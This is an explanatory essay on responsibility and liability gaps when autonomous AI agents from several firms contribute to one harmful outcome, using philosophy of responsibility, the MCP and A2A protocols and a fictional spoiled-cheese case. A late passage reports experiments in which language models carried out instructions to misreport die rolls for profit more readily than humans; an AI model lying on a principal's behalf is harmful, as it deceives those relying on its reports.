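# Responsibility gaps when autonomous AI agents act across organizational boundaries

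## Responsibility, liability and the firms behind one AI agent's action

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems right to hold someone responsible, although no one meets the conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias started the present debate in 2004, when he argued that learning machines cause such harms because no one can control or foresee what they do. Other philosophers disagree. A liability gap is a harm for which the law makes no one pay, whether or not anyone is morally responsible.

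Both gaps have become a practical worry as AI agents have spread. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. One action by an agent can depend on products from five or more firms and may harm someone who dealt with none of them.

Responsibility can be unclear even with simpler systems. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for people starting businesses. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts that it told owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. The model generated these answers without anyone at City Hall having coded them. Three Harvard researchers whose work Farrar describes still consider this a fairly easy case, because a public body ran the chatbot and has to correct its errors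 and compensate anyone they harmed. When an agent passes part of its job to other firms' software, the result has no such single owner.

### Five senses of "responsible"

A café guest writes on her order that she has a nut allergy. The cook reads the note but is in a hurry and puts walnuts on her salad anyway. A waiter who never saw the order serves it, and the guest spends a night in hospital. Who is responsible depends on what we mean by "responsible".

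Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome. The cook and the waiter both have it, but a person can cause an outcome without being blameworthy for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. He had no reason to expect it, so he may well not deserve blame. The waiter likewise had no reason to expect the harm he helped cause. The cook is blameworthy, since he knew of the allergy and could have left the walnuts off.

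Answerability means owing others an explanation. The café's manager was at home that day and perhaps did nothing wrong, yet the guest can fairly expect her to explain how the kitchen treats allergy notes. Legal liability means the law can impose a consequence, usually an order to pay. The company that owns the café will probably owe the hospital bill, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Responsibility can also mean a forward-looking duty. The cook was responsible for keeping nuts out of the salad before the guest took a bite, much as a lawyer has responsibilities to a client whether or not anything goes wrong.

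The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made similar distinctions in the 1960s. According to *Hart on Responsibility*, he separated role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility, and introduced them with the story of a sea captain who had charge of his passengers' safety (a role) and lost the ship after getting drunk every night (a cause). The café example leaves out capacity, which covers the mental powers a person must have before blame makes sense. Small children lack these powers, so they can cause harm without being to blame for it.

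Answerability also depends on capacity. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds at the core of Hart's theory an idea at least as old as Aristotle, that people are answerable for their actions because they can understand the considerations that bear on them and can direct their own behaviour. Answerability therefore requires less than blame does. The café manager has both capacities, although she did not know about the walnuts and could not have stopped them that afternoon.

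Courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis appears in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). If that is right, a claimant would have to hold a person or a firm responsible, not the software.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for praise or blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control, or freedom, in acting. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that the person was aware enough of what she was doing and what might come of it.

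One common view is that people have adequate control over what they do if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this view in 1969 with an example in which Jones does something for his own reasons, while Black stands by, ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute whether the example really removes every alternative. On either side's account, someone who made no decision about an event had no direct control over it, and people whose software acts for them are often in that position.

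The encyclopedia illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem blameworthy. To be blameworthy, he would plausibly have to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and some alternative open to him.

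Philosophers disagree about how specific the awareness of consequences must be. Some hold that John must have believed that an event of just this kind, such as a broken arm, could follow. Others require only that he believed someone might get hurt, and many ask only whether he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The choice matters a great deal for software, because everyone at a vendor knows that some of an AI model's outputs will be wrong, but no one foresees the particular errors.

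Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign about the treadmill, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for his ignorance and therefore, at least in part, for Mary's injury. Michael Zimmerman has built a sceptical argument on this. If blame requires awareness, John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he was aware at the time that he was doing wrong and might end up ignorant of something important. People rarely are, so on this view much ordinary blame lacks a basis. The usual reply is that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems to be at fault, although she was not thinking of the danger at that moment. Anyone who accepts this reply can also blame firms for dangers that their staff knew of in general but did not have in mind at the time.

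The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record that some philosophers count knowledge as part of control. This view is somewhat plausible, because someone who does not know what a button does hardly controls what happens when they press it.

A different tradition judges blame by its effects. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where a reward or punishment would influence people's motives. On this view responsibility gaps would be very rare, since a penalty would nearly always make some firm more careful. R. Jay Wallace objects that the theory leaves out the attitude towards a wrongdoer that blame involves, and in exceptional cases it could justify treating someone as blameworthy even when everyone knows that person is innocent. Most people who worry about responsibility gaps have backward-looking blame in mind.

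### How several firms come to stand behind one action

Several parties contribute to an AI agent's action, some of them before anyone gives the agent a task. A model developer trains the AI model. An agent vendor builds the model into an agent, adding instructions, limits and connections to other systems, and sells it. A deployer, which may be a firm or a private person, uses the agent for its own purposes, often giving it a broad goal and no list of steps.

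While it pursues the goal, the agent makes tool calls, which are requests to other programs, often run by other firms, to supply data or carry out an action. The firm that runs the program is the tool provider. The agent may also delegate part of the job to another firm's agent, which has its own deployer, vendor and model developer. The chain is the set of firms whose models, software, tools or agents contributed to one outcome.

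Jordi Weinstock, one of the Harvard researchers in Farrar's article, describes a person who gives a task to an agent that divides the work among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct what happened. In June 2026, PYMNTS reported Frankfurt Kurnit's view that responsibility becomes much harder to assign when agents from different vendors work in one process. PYMNTS added that such cases had not fully reached the courts.

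Two open standards now make these connections routine. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and which connects an agent to tools. The agent's side sends the name of a tool and the values to use, and the tool provider's server sends back a result. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a request to a weather tool for New York, which returns 72°F and partly cloudy. The server may itself call other services before it replies. The standard lets the model select and call tools on its own, and it recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call. The current version was released on 28 July 2026, when the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

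Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects one agent to another. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes a typical exchange. The requesting agent reads the remote agent's public "agent card", a file that lists what the remote agent can do and how to reach it, and then sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task, reports on its progress and returns the output. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) stresses that the requester cannot see the remote agent's model, memory, tools or plan. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. By then more than 150 organisations backed A2A, and firms were running it in supply chains and financial services, according to *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026). In November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

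Eon, a cloud data company, uses both MCP and A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon's engineering team writes that an MCP tool returns data for the caller to interpret, while a remote agent reached through A2A interprets the data itself and returns a finished answer. The team also found that A2A doesn't specify where to put the identity of the person making the request.

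### The cold-store example

The following case is fictional, including all its firms and sums of money.

| Party | Place in the case |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the AI model inside the logistics agent |
| Agent vendor | Built the logistics agent on that model and sold it to the wholesaler |
| Grocery wholesaler | Deployer of the logistics agent |
| Tool provider | Runs a service that supplies storage temperatures for foods |
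| Warehouse company | Runs the cold store and deploys its own booking agent |
| Farm cooperative | Owns the goods; has a contract with the wholesaler only |
| Shopper | Has no contract with any firm in the chain |

The wholesaler has given its logistics agent the standing goal of finding suitable cold storage for incoming goods at a low price. When a consignment of soft cheese from the cooperative is due, the agent asks the tool provider for the right storage temperature and receives 12°C instead of the correct 4°C. It then instructs the warehouse company's booking agent to reserve a room at 12°C for six days. The booking agent accepts the task, sets the room to that temperature and returns a confirmation.

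The cheese, worth $400,000, spoils. Some of it reaches shops before anyone notices, and a shopper who eats it falls ill and has $30,000 in medical costs. No employee of any firm saw the wrong step.

Nothing in the exchange looked like a fault. Model Context Protocol (MCP) results can carry an error flag, but the tool provider's server had no error to report. A tool provider can also declare the format of its results, and MCP recommends that the receiving side check them against it. That check would catch a word where a number belongs, but not a 12 where the value should be 4. The facts don't establish why the value was wrong or whether any of the firms could have caught it at reasonable cost.

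In the café, the cook knew about the allergy and could have acted on it, but no one in the cold-store example was in that position. The wrong value, the agent that relied on it and the booking agent that carried out the instruction were all causally responsible for the spoilage. Several firms had forward-looking duties to keep accurate data or to handle food safely. The wholesaler surely owes the cooperative an explanation, though it may need other firms' records to give one. Blame is much less certain, because no individual knew of the error and each firm can point to the others' contributions. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

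Uncertainty about blame does not settle who bears the $430,000. The law sometimes makes a firm pay when it was not at fault, and sometimes leaves the victim with the loss even though someone behaved badly. The cooperative and the shopper still lack consequence ownership, meaning an identified person or firm that must answer and pay for the outcome. Their case raises the separate questions of whether anyone is responsible for what happened and whether the law can make anyone pay for it.

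## The argument that no one controls or foresees what the machine does

If Matthias is right, perhaps no one is morally responsible for the spoiled cheese in the cold-store example. His argument is about machines in general, and philosophers have objected to nearly every step of it. Some of their objections work better for a single weapon or lift than for software that relies on several firms.

### Matthias's learning machines

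Matthias's *The responsibility gap* begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. Matthias explains this by control. The operator gains control of the machine through its operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man uses a candle normally and burns down his house, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

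Sometimes no one is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Visibility is bad because of a sandstorm, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible for the loss, so society bears it, as it does with other accidents.

Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator did not send it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. Matthias gives a similar example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on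 the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented that wait.

Errors in a system that learns by trial and error differ from ordinary defects because the system has to try things that may fail. Its maker could not rule out every error without also ruling out the learning.

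Matthias does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
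3. So neither of them is responsible for harm that comes from behaviour they could not predict or control.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So there are harms for which no one is responsible, although it seems that someone should be.

Matthias assumes without argument that the machine is not responsible. He says little about why the learning vehicle leaves a gap while the loss of the vehicle in the sandstorm was just an accident. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, suggests an answer. He holds that a gap arises only if something that can act but cannot be morally responsible does a thing for which no one is responsible, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. This excludes floods and landslides. Himmelreich admits that it also seems to include the behaviour of animals, which few people regard as a moral puzzle, and he doubts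 that gaps are always a problem.

Matthias thought that society could either stop using learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

### Sparrow's weapon

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The weapon had reasons for the attack. It might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try for the bombing.

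Sparrow first considers the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

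The armed forces prefer to hold the officer who sent the weapon responsible. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks a weapon that really chose its own targets would be different, because the officer's orders would influence its choices without determining them. That leaves the machine, and Sparrow argues that we cannot hold it responsible because we cannot punish it.

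He concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that families of the dead are entitled to know who that is and what the reasons were. He allows for occasional accidents but not for a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible. An army could decide to hold the officer responsible anyway, but then it might punish the officer unfairly.

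The argument depends on a machine that is autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear it. Sparrow defends this possibility by comparing such machines to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be responsible for them. The comparison makes it plausible that such agents exist, but it gives less support to the claim that the adults are not responsible. Most people would blame a commander who armed a ten-year-old for the killings that followed, probably more harshly than if he had sent an adult.

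Sparrow says that having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that combat is becoming too fast for this. The person may also rely on wrong information. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who makes the final decision but relies on a display that uses AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. If a clerk at the wholesaler had been required to approve the cheese booking, the clerk might likewise have relied on the tool provider's figure of 12°C.

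### Control over a risk

Himmelreich argues that the officer has control after all. He defines control by what would have happened with and without an order. A person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

He presents this as sufficient for control, but not as the only kind of control. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, then loses contact with it. The weapon bombs a particular target. In similar situations it would have bombed another target or none, so the commander did not control whether it bombed this one. But she did control the broader outcome that the weapon would go out and bomb either some target or none. If she had kept it on the ground, there would have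 been no risk of a wrongful bombing.

Himmelreich supports this with two cases that involve no AI. In the first, a killer starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. He has no control over which one dies, but he is obviously responsible. A commander, unlike the killer, may have good intentions, so the second case is a rescue. The head of a mountain rescue team knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may have done nothing blameworthy, but she has to answer for taking the risk. Himmelreich thinks the same applies to Sparrow's commander, whether the weapon mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target or attacks them knowingly.

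This reply is good but limited. Taken literally, "some target or no target" excludes nothing, so the commander controls little more than the launch itself. That control makes her answerable for launching. She would also be blameworthy if she was reckless or negligent, but Himmelreich leaves that question to the details of each case. He therefore shows that someone usually owes an explanation, but does much less to establish whether someone is always to blame.

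Himmelreich also compares the weapon to a soldier under the commander's authority. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, objects to a legal version of this comparison. Superior responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' war crimes, presupposes a relationship between individuals, and control in that relationship differs from control over a weapon. Himmelreich can probably accept this, since his definition of control does not require the weapon to resemble a soldier.

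A chain of firms is a bigger difficulty. Himmelreich assumes that no two commanders are in charge of the same region, but in the cold-store example several firms had a say over the same room. If the wholesaler had booked by hand, with the same temperature service, the cheese might still have spoiled. In that case, the wholesaler's decision to use the agent would not meet Himmelreich's test for control over the loss. The wholesaler did control whether its agent could book storage without a check, but that is a smaller thing to answer for.

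### Blame for releasing something unpredictable

Even if no one could foresee a particular harm, someone may have known that the machine was unpredictable. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that everyday ideas about responsibility can handle such cases. A person who knows that she cannot predict a machine may be to blame for choosing to use it anyway.

Philosophers call this tracing because they follow blame back to an earlier point when the person still had control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, John is to blame for Mary's broken arm because he threw away the treadmill's instructions without reading them.

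Himmelreich shows where tracing fits into the debate with three claims that cannot all be true: the commander had no control over this bombing, responsibility for something requires control over it, and the commander is responsible for this bombing. Tracing theories reject the second claim, since they hold that control over something earlier can be enough. Himmelreich prefers to reject the third and say that the commander is responsible for the risk she took but not, strictly speaking, for the bombing. Others reject the first by using a weaker definition of control, on which she did control the bombing. Each of these responses blocks the argument for a responsibility gap.

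Matthias anticipated part of this in a note, where he says that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not warn buyers properly, but he calls that a different point. He also thinks statistics are useless for deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors.

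That conclusion seems hasty. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 50,000 bookings a year and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. The wholesaler should expect about five bad bookings a year, although it can't know which ones. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit either. If blame required foresight of the exact event, hardly anyone would be to blame for taking a risk. Himmelreich adds that people must meet higher standards of foresight when the stakes are high, and that any commander knows a weapon may hit the wrong people.

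*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, a May 2026 essay, separates being unable to see how a system reached a decision from being unable to predict its behaviour. It points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque too, and that an AI system can at least record the information it considered and the options it rejected. The essay treats insufficient predictability as the real ethical problem, since commanders must be able to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects. If that is right, a commander who cannot foresee them has a reason not to use the weapon, and using it anyway is the kind of earlier choice to which responsibility can be traced.

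The best reply to tracing is that the earlier choice may have been a good one. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. Some healthy patients will therefore hear that they have cancer, which can cause them great distress and expense. But the designers chose the less dangerous kind of error, and patients might be worse off without the system, so it is hard to see what the designers should be blamed for.

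There are also cases in between. A vendor might skip one afternoon of testing, a small fault, and its agent might then cause a death. The vendor is partly to blame, but perhaps not enough to match the severity of the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) mention in *Artificial agents* that one could define a responsibility gap by degrees, to include such shortfalls in blame.

Whether this is a real shortfall depends on an old dispute about luck. Many people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who was just as drunk and got home safely. If they are right, bad results can increase blame, and the vendor may deserve more than it would for the skipped afternoon alone. If they are wrong, blame depends only on how badly the person chose, and we never had reason to expect it to match the harm. Either way, the gap is smaller than it first appears, though the first view requires us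 to accept that luck affects how blameworthy people are.

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. This would give the patient with the false diagnosis someone to turn to, but it does not affect Matthias's claim about blame.

### Whether the machine could be blamed

Matthias and Sparrow both rely on the premise that the machine is blameless, which has fewer critics than the other premises. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish minimal agents, which have something like beliefs and goals and can act on them, from moral agents, which can also recognise moral reasons and respond to them in their actions. They provisionally treat autonomous machines as minimal agents.

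Sparrow sets a higher bar, arguing that holding a machine responsible makes sense only if punishing it does, and that punishment requires that the machine can suffer. Switching it off or withholding something it was programmed to seek would not be enough. If we punished the machine and later found it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would no longer spare a life.

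These tests can give different results. Current AI models can discuss moral reasons at length and often act in line with them, so it is harder than it was in 2007 to say that no machine responds to moral reasons. This does not show that they can suffer. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on responding to reasons will therefore find this premise less secure than someone who shares Sparrow's view of punishment.

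In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap, treating moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can include new kinds of technology. This is easiest to understand for accountability, the part of the practice in which people respond to how someone treated others. People could object to what a machine did, correct it, restrict what it may do or take it out of service without assuming that it feels guilt.

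People do respond to software in these ways, and the response can prevent further harm. But the farm cooperative would gain little, because correcting the wholesaler's agent would neither pay for the cheese nor explain why no one noticed the temperature. An essay published by AIhub also warns that describing software that works independently as a moral agent can help the people behind it deflect responsibility. Tigard's view need not encourage this, since people can hold a machine to account and still blame its maker, but a firm would surely prefer that its customers direct their complaints at the software.

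### A shortage of control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp agree with Tigard that there are no responsibility gaps, but for a different reason. They argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that the gap is in control, and their 2024 article extends the argument to organisations. In their view, some harms are accidents for which no blame is fitting, while others warrant indirect blame for people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators who could have prevented the harm earlier.

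Defenders of responsibility gaps will say this begs the question. Bombing surrendering soldiers does not look like an accident, and we would blame a human who did it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can answer that the attack is terrible but that a weapon without moral agency cannot do wrong, just as a bear that kills a hiker does no wrong. If everyone who built and sent the weapon had acted reasonably, there would be nothing to blame anyone for. I find this more convincing for the lift than for the bombing, because telling the soldiers' families that it was an accident seems inadequate.

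Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue for a duty to close control gaps, and their argument does not depend on who wins this dispute. A control gap exists when the control a machine exercises falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. The warehouse company's booking agent could set a room to any temperature, but nothing in the example suggests that it could tell whether 12°C was safe for soft cheese. That is plausibly a control gap, and it existed before anything spoiled. Under the duty they propose, people must close such gaps far enough that the remaining risk is morally acceptable. They could do this by giving the machine moral agency, keeping meaningful human control over it, using safety engineering or relying on social control.

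In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one for cases in which we do not know whom to blame and one for misaligned control. The distinction is useful in cases like the cold store, where better records would help identify whom to blame but would not fix a booking agent that accepts any temperature.

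### Agents whose models do not learn in use

Most current AI agents do not fit Matthias's premise about learning. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, usually stay fixed while customers use it. Unlike the lift, which adjusts itself after each busy morning, the wholesaler's agent keeps the same weights from one booking to the next.

This gives the agent vendor an advantage that the lift manufacturer lacked. The vendor can test the same model its customers will use, and can often rerun a case that goes wrong. The advantage is limited because vendors replace their models, and because some agents save notes that change how they handle later tasks. Those agents do learn in use, in a way, although their weights stay the same.

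Matthias's argument rests on more than learning in use. He also discusses neural networks that finish training before anyone uses them. Their makers cannot read what the network has stored and have to infer it from tests. He adds that software agents act out of their creators' sight, so a creator may hear of a fault too late to step in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his argument without mentioning learning, as a worry about growing complexity and the loss of direct control.

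A better version of the premise for today's agents is that neither the vendor nor the deployer can predict or control every step when an agent pursues a broad goal with inputs and tools that no one checked in advance. In the cold-store example, the agent vendor could not have tested every consignment or every answer an outside service might return. The same model might have booked the right room if it had been given the right temperature.

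This version of the premise is true of many agents, but it supports Matthias's conclusion less well than the version based on learning. He thought anyone who uses a machine that learns must accept some errors. But people decide how broad an agent's goal is and which tools it can choose from, and they can decide differently. The wholesaler could have required a person to approve bookings for food that spoils easily. The vendor could have had the agent compare temperatures with a second source, and the warehouse company could have made its booking agent flag any booking that put cheese in a warm room. Each precaution has drawbacks, and approving everything by hand would remove much of the reason for having an agent. Matthias makes a similar point about the cancer system, which no one would need if an expert were always there to check it.

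The AIhub essay argues that ethics frameworks for individual models cannot govern the behaviour that emerges when agents are connected. That may be true of some systems, but the cheese case was more ordinary. No one could have predicted that the temperature would be wrong that day, but anyone who builds or uses such agents knows that data is sometimes wrong. If a simple, inexpensive check would have caught the error, someone is probably to blame for leaving the check out. If every firm had already taken reasonable care, Matthias would be right that no one is to blame for the loss, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it an accident.

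## Which kinds of responsibility can go missing, and whether that matters

Suppose the wholesaler's insurer pays the full $430,000 within a month of the cold-store loss. The cooperative and the shopper have their money, but no one has told them why an agent booked a warm room for soft cheese. No one has accepted any blame, and the same thing could happen again.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that four kinds of responsibility can be missing after such a loss, for different reasons. The first is culpability, their term for the blame that Matthias wrote about. The others are moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

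### Four gaps

Culpability is missing when people cause avoidable harm but each has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car from one company, with digital systems from a second, machine learning from a third and data from many other drivers. Government agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the person at the wheel. If the car crashes, perhaps none of these people or organizations could have predicted or prevented it.

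This gap exists partly because there are many contributors, a problem bureaucracies and corporations had long before AI. Software makes it worse when no one can predict its behaviour or see how it reached a result. In the cold-store example, the firms might welcome the gap, but the cooperative and the shopper would feel it most because they may be angry and have no one to direct that anger at.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain oneself to others, as the café's manager must. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient. One reason is that even the system's designers cannot fully understand how it tells a positive case from a negative one. Another is trade secrecy, since developers often hide the workings of systems they do understand.

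This gap would affect employees as well as victims. The wholesaler's manager has to answer to the cooperative but has no reasons to give. More transparent software would only partly help her, because a record might show exactly how the agent turned a reply of 12°C into a booking, but not whose job it was to question the number.

Public accountability requires officials to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Caseworkers who met citizens in person used to make many of the decisions that now depend on programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Governments also buy software from private firms, which voters cannot vote out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not disclose why their systems for allocating welfare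 benefits had failed in some US states.

This gap does not arise in the cold-store example because no public body is involved. If a city's school-meals office had deployed the logistics agent, the city council would have been entitled to an explanation, and the office might have had to ask four private firms for one.

Active responsibility is a forward-looking duty, like the cook's duty to keep nuts out of the salad, but it also includes promoting goals that society shares. People may fail in this duty because they are unaware of it, like a manager who believes that her product makes life more comfortable and that its effects on privacy are not her concern. Others know their duty but lack the training or the will to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the laws of war but use a new weapon illegally because of poor training or pressure from superiors.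 In a chain of firms, this gap exists before anything goes wrong. The tool provider's engineers might see their job as returning numbers quickly and never consider that someone will eat the food.

Only the first of these is clearly a gap in Matthias's sense, where no one meets the conditions for being responsible. A contractor that refuses to disclose why its system failed may well owe an explanation. An engineer who ignores safety because she doesn't care about it is at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can reply that victims are no better off when a duty exists and no one fulfils it. That is true, but the remedy is different when someone already has the duty, because the task is then to make that person fulfil it.

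One kind of responsibility can be present without another. The insurer's payment compensates the victims but does not explain the loss. The tool provider might trace the wrong temperature to a conversion error that no reasonable test would have caught, which would explain the loss without making anyone blameworthy. The wholesaler could dismiss a junior employee, which would give the cooperative someone to blame, perhaps unfairly, but no explanation.

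These kinds of responsibility also affect one another. Training people in their active responsibilities can make it easier to blame them fairly later, because a manager who knows she must prevent accidents has a poor excuse for selling an unpredictable car.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat compensation mainly as something that blame helps to secure, rather than as a separate gap alongside the four. A European Commission expert group listed a separate compensation gap in a 2020 report on automated vehicles. This seems better, because the law can often make someone pay without deciding that anyone is to blame.

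### Someone to punish

Some victims want someone punished, as well as compensation and an explanation. Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and that they will often find no one when a machine caused the harm.

Danaher cites a series of studies by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people punish according to how serious a wrong was and how blameworthy the offender was, even if they say they favour deterrence. As machines take on more activities, they will cause more of the harm that makes people want to punish. But Danaher agrees with Matthias and Sparrow that often neither the machine nor its makers will be fit to blame. He also thinks that ordinary negligence is not enough to justify retribution. If a large team built the machine, each member's share of the blame may also be tiny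 compared with the harm.

This gap is odd because people who believe in retribution think wrongdoers should get what they deserve, and here no one who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what people may do when their desire to punish has no fitting target. They may choose a scapegoat, or lose trust in courts that find no one to punish. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Danaher also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, whose arguments people might take more seriously once punishment so often has no target.

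Danaher thinks compensation is much easier to arrange than punishment. The law can make one party pay for another's acts, or pay even when it was not at fault, and governments can set up insurance funds. Punishing someone who was not at fault is harder to justify. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of the crimes. A rule that made technology executives answer for everything their machines did could be unfair in the same way.

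Punishing firms may not satisfy people either. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and were unhappy with fines on banks. A shopper who became ill from the cheese might feel the same about a fine on the warehouse company.

### Experiments on blame and delegation

People blame machines to some extent. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds that Danaher describes, participants held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. An explanation should not matter much to whether a robot is blameworthy. Danaher worries that manufacturers could exploit such quirks by designing robots that attract blame the manufacturers deserve.

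*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies that asked a total of 3,559 people about punishing machines. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states. They doubted that the punishment would deter anyone or give wrongdoers what they deserved, and they did not want machines to own the assets needed to pay a fine.

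*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human who did the same task, but assigned the human more forward-looking responsibility. They expected both to justify their decisions.

These results support Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone or something to punish. They are weaker evidence about how real victims would react, because the participants read about imagined or adapted cases and had lost nothing themselves. An opinion survey also cannot show whether anyone deserves the blame, so the booking agent could be the wrong target even if most people blamed it for the spoiled cheese.

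Other experiments test whether delegating to a machine makes people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In many, participants saw the roll of a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. In one version, where they instead gave a machine a general goal by choosing a setting between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. Human assistants were much more likely than language models to refuse instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicit prohibitions made the models cheat less, but usually did not stop them altogether.

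Participants who chose profit over accuracy could easily guess that the machine would cheat, so they were to blame for the cheating and there was no gap in culpability. The finding bears more on active responsibility, since many people who would not lie themselves were willing to set a goal that led a machine to lie for them. A firm might use vague instructions to its agent in the same way. But the sums were small and each participant dealt with one machine, so the studies are only indirect evidence about firms whose agents deal with one another.

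### Whether a gap does any harm

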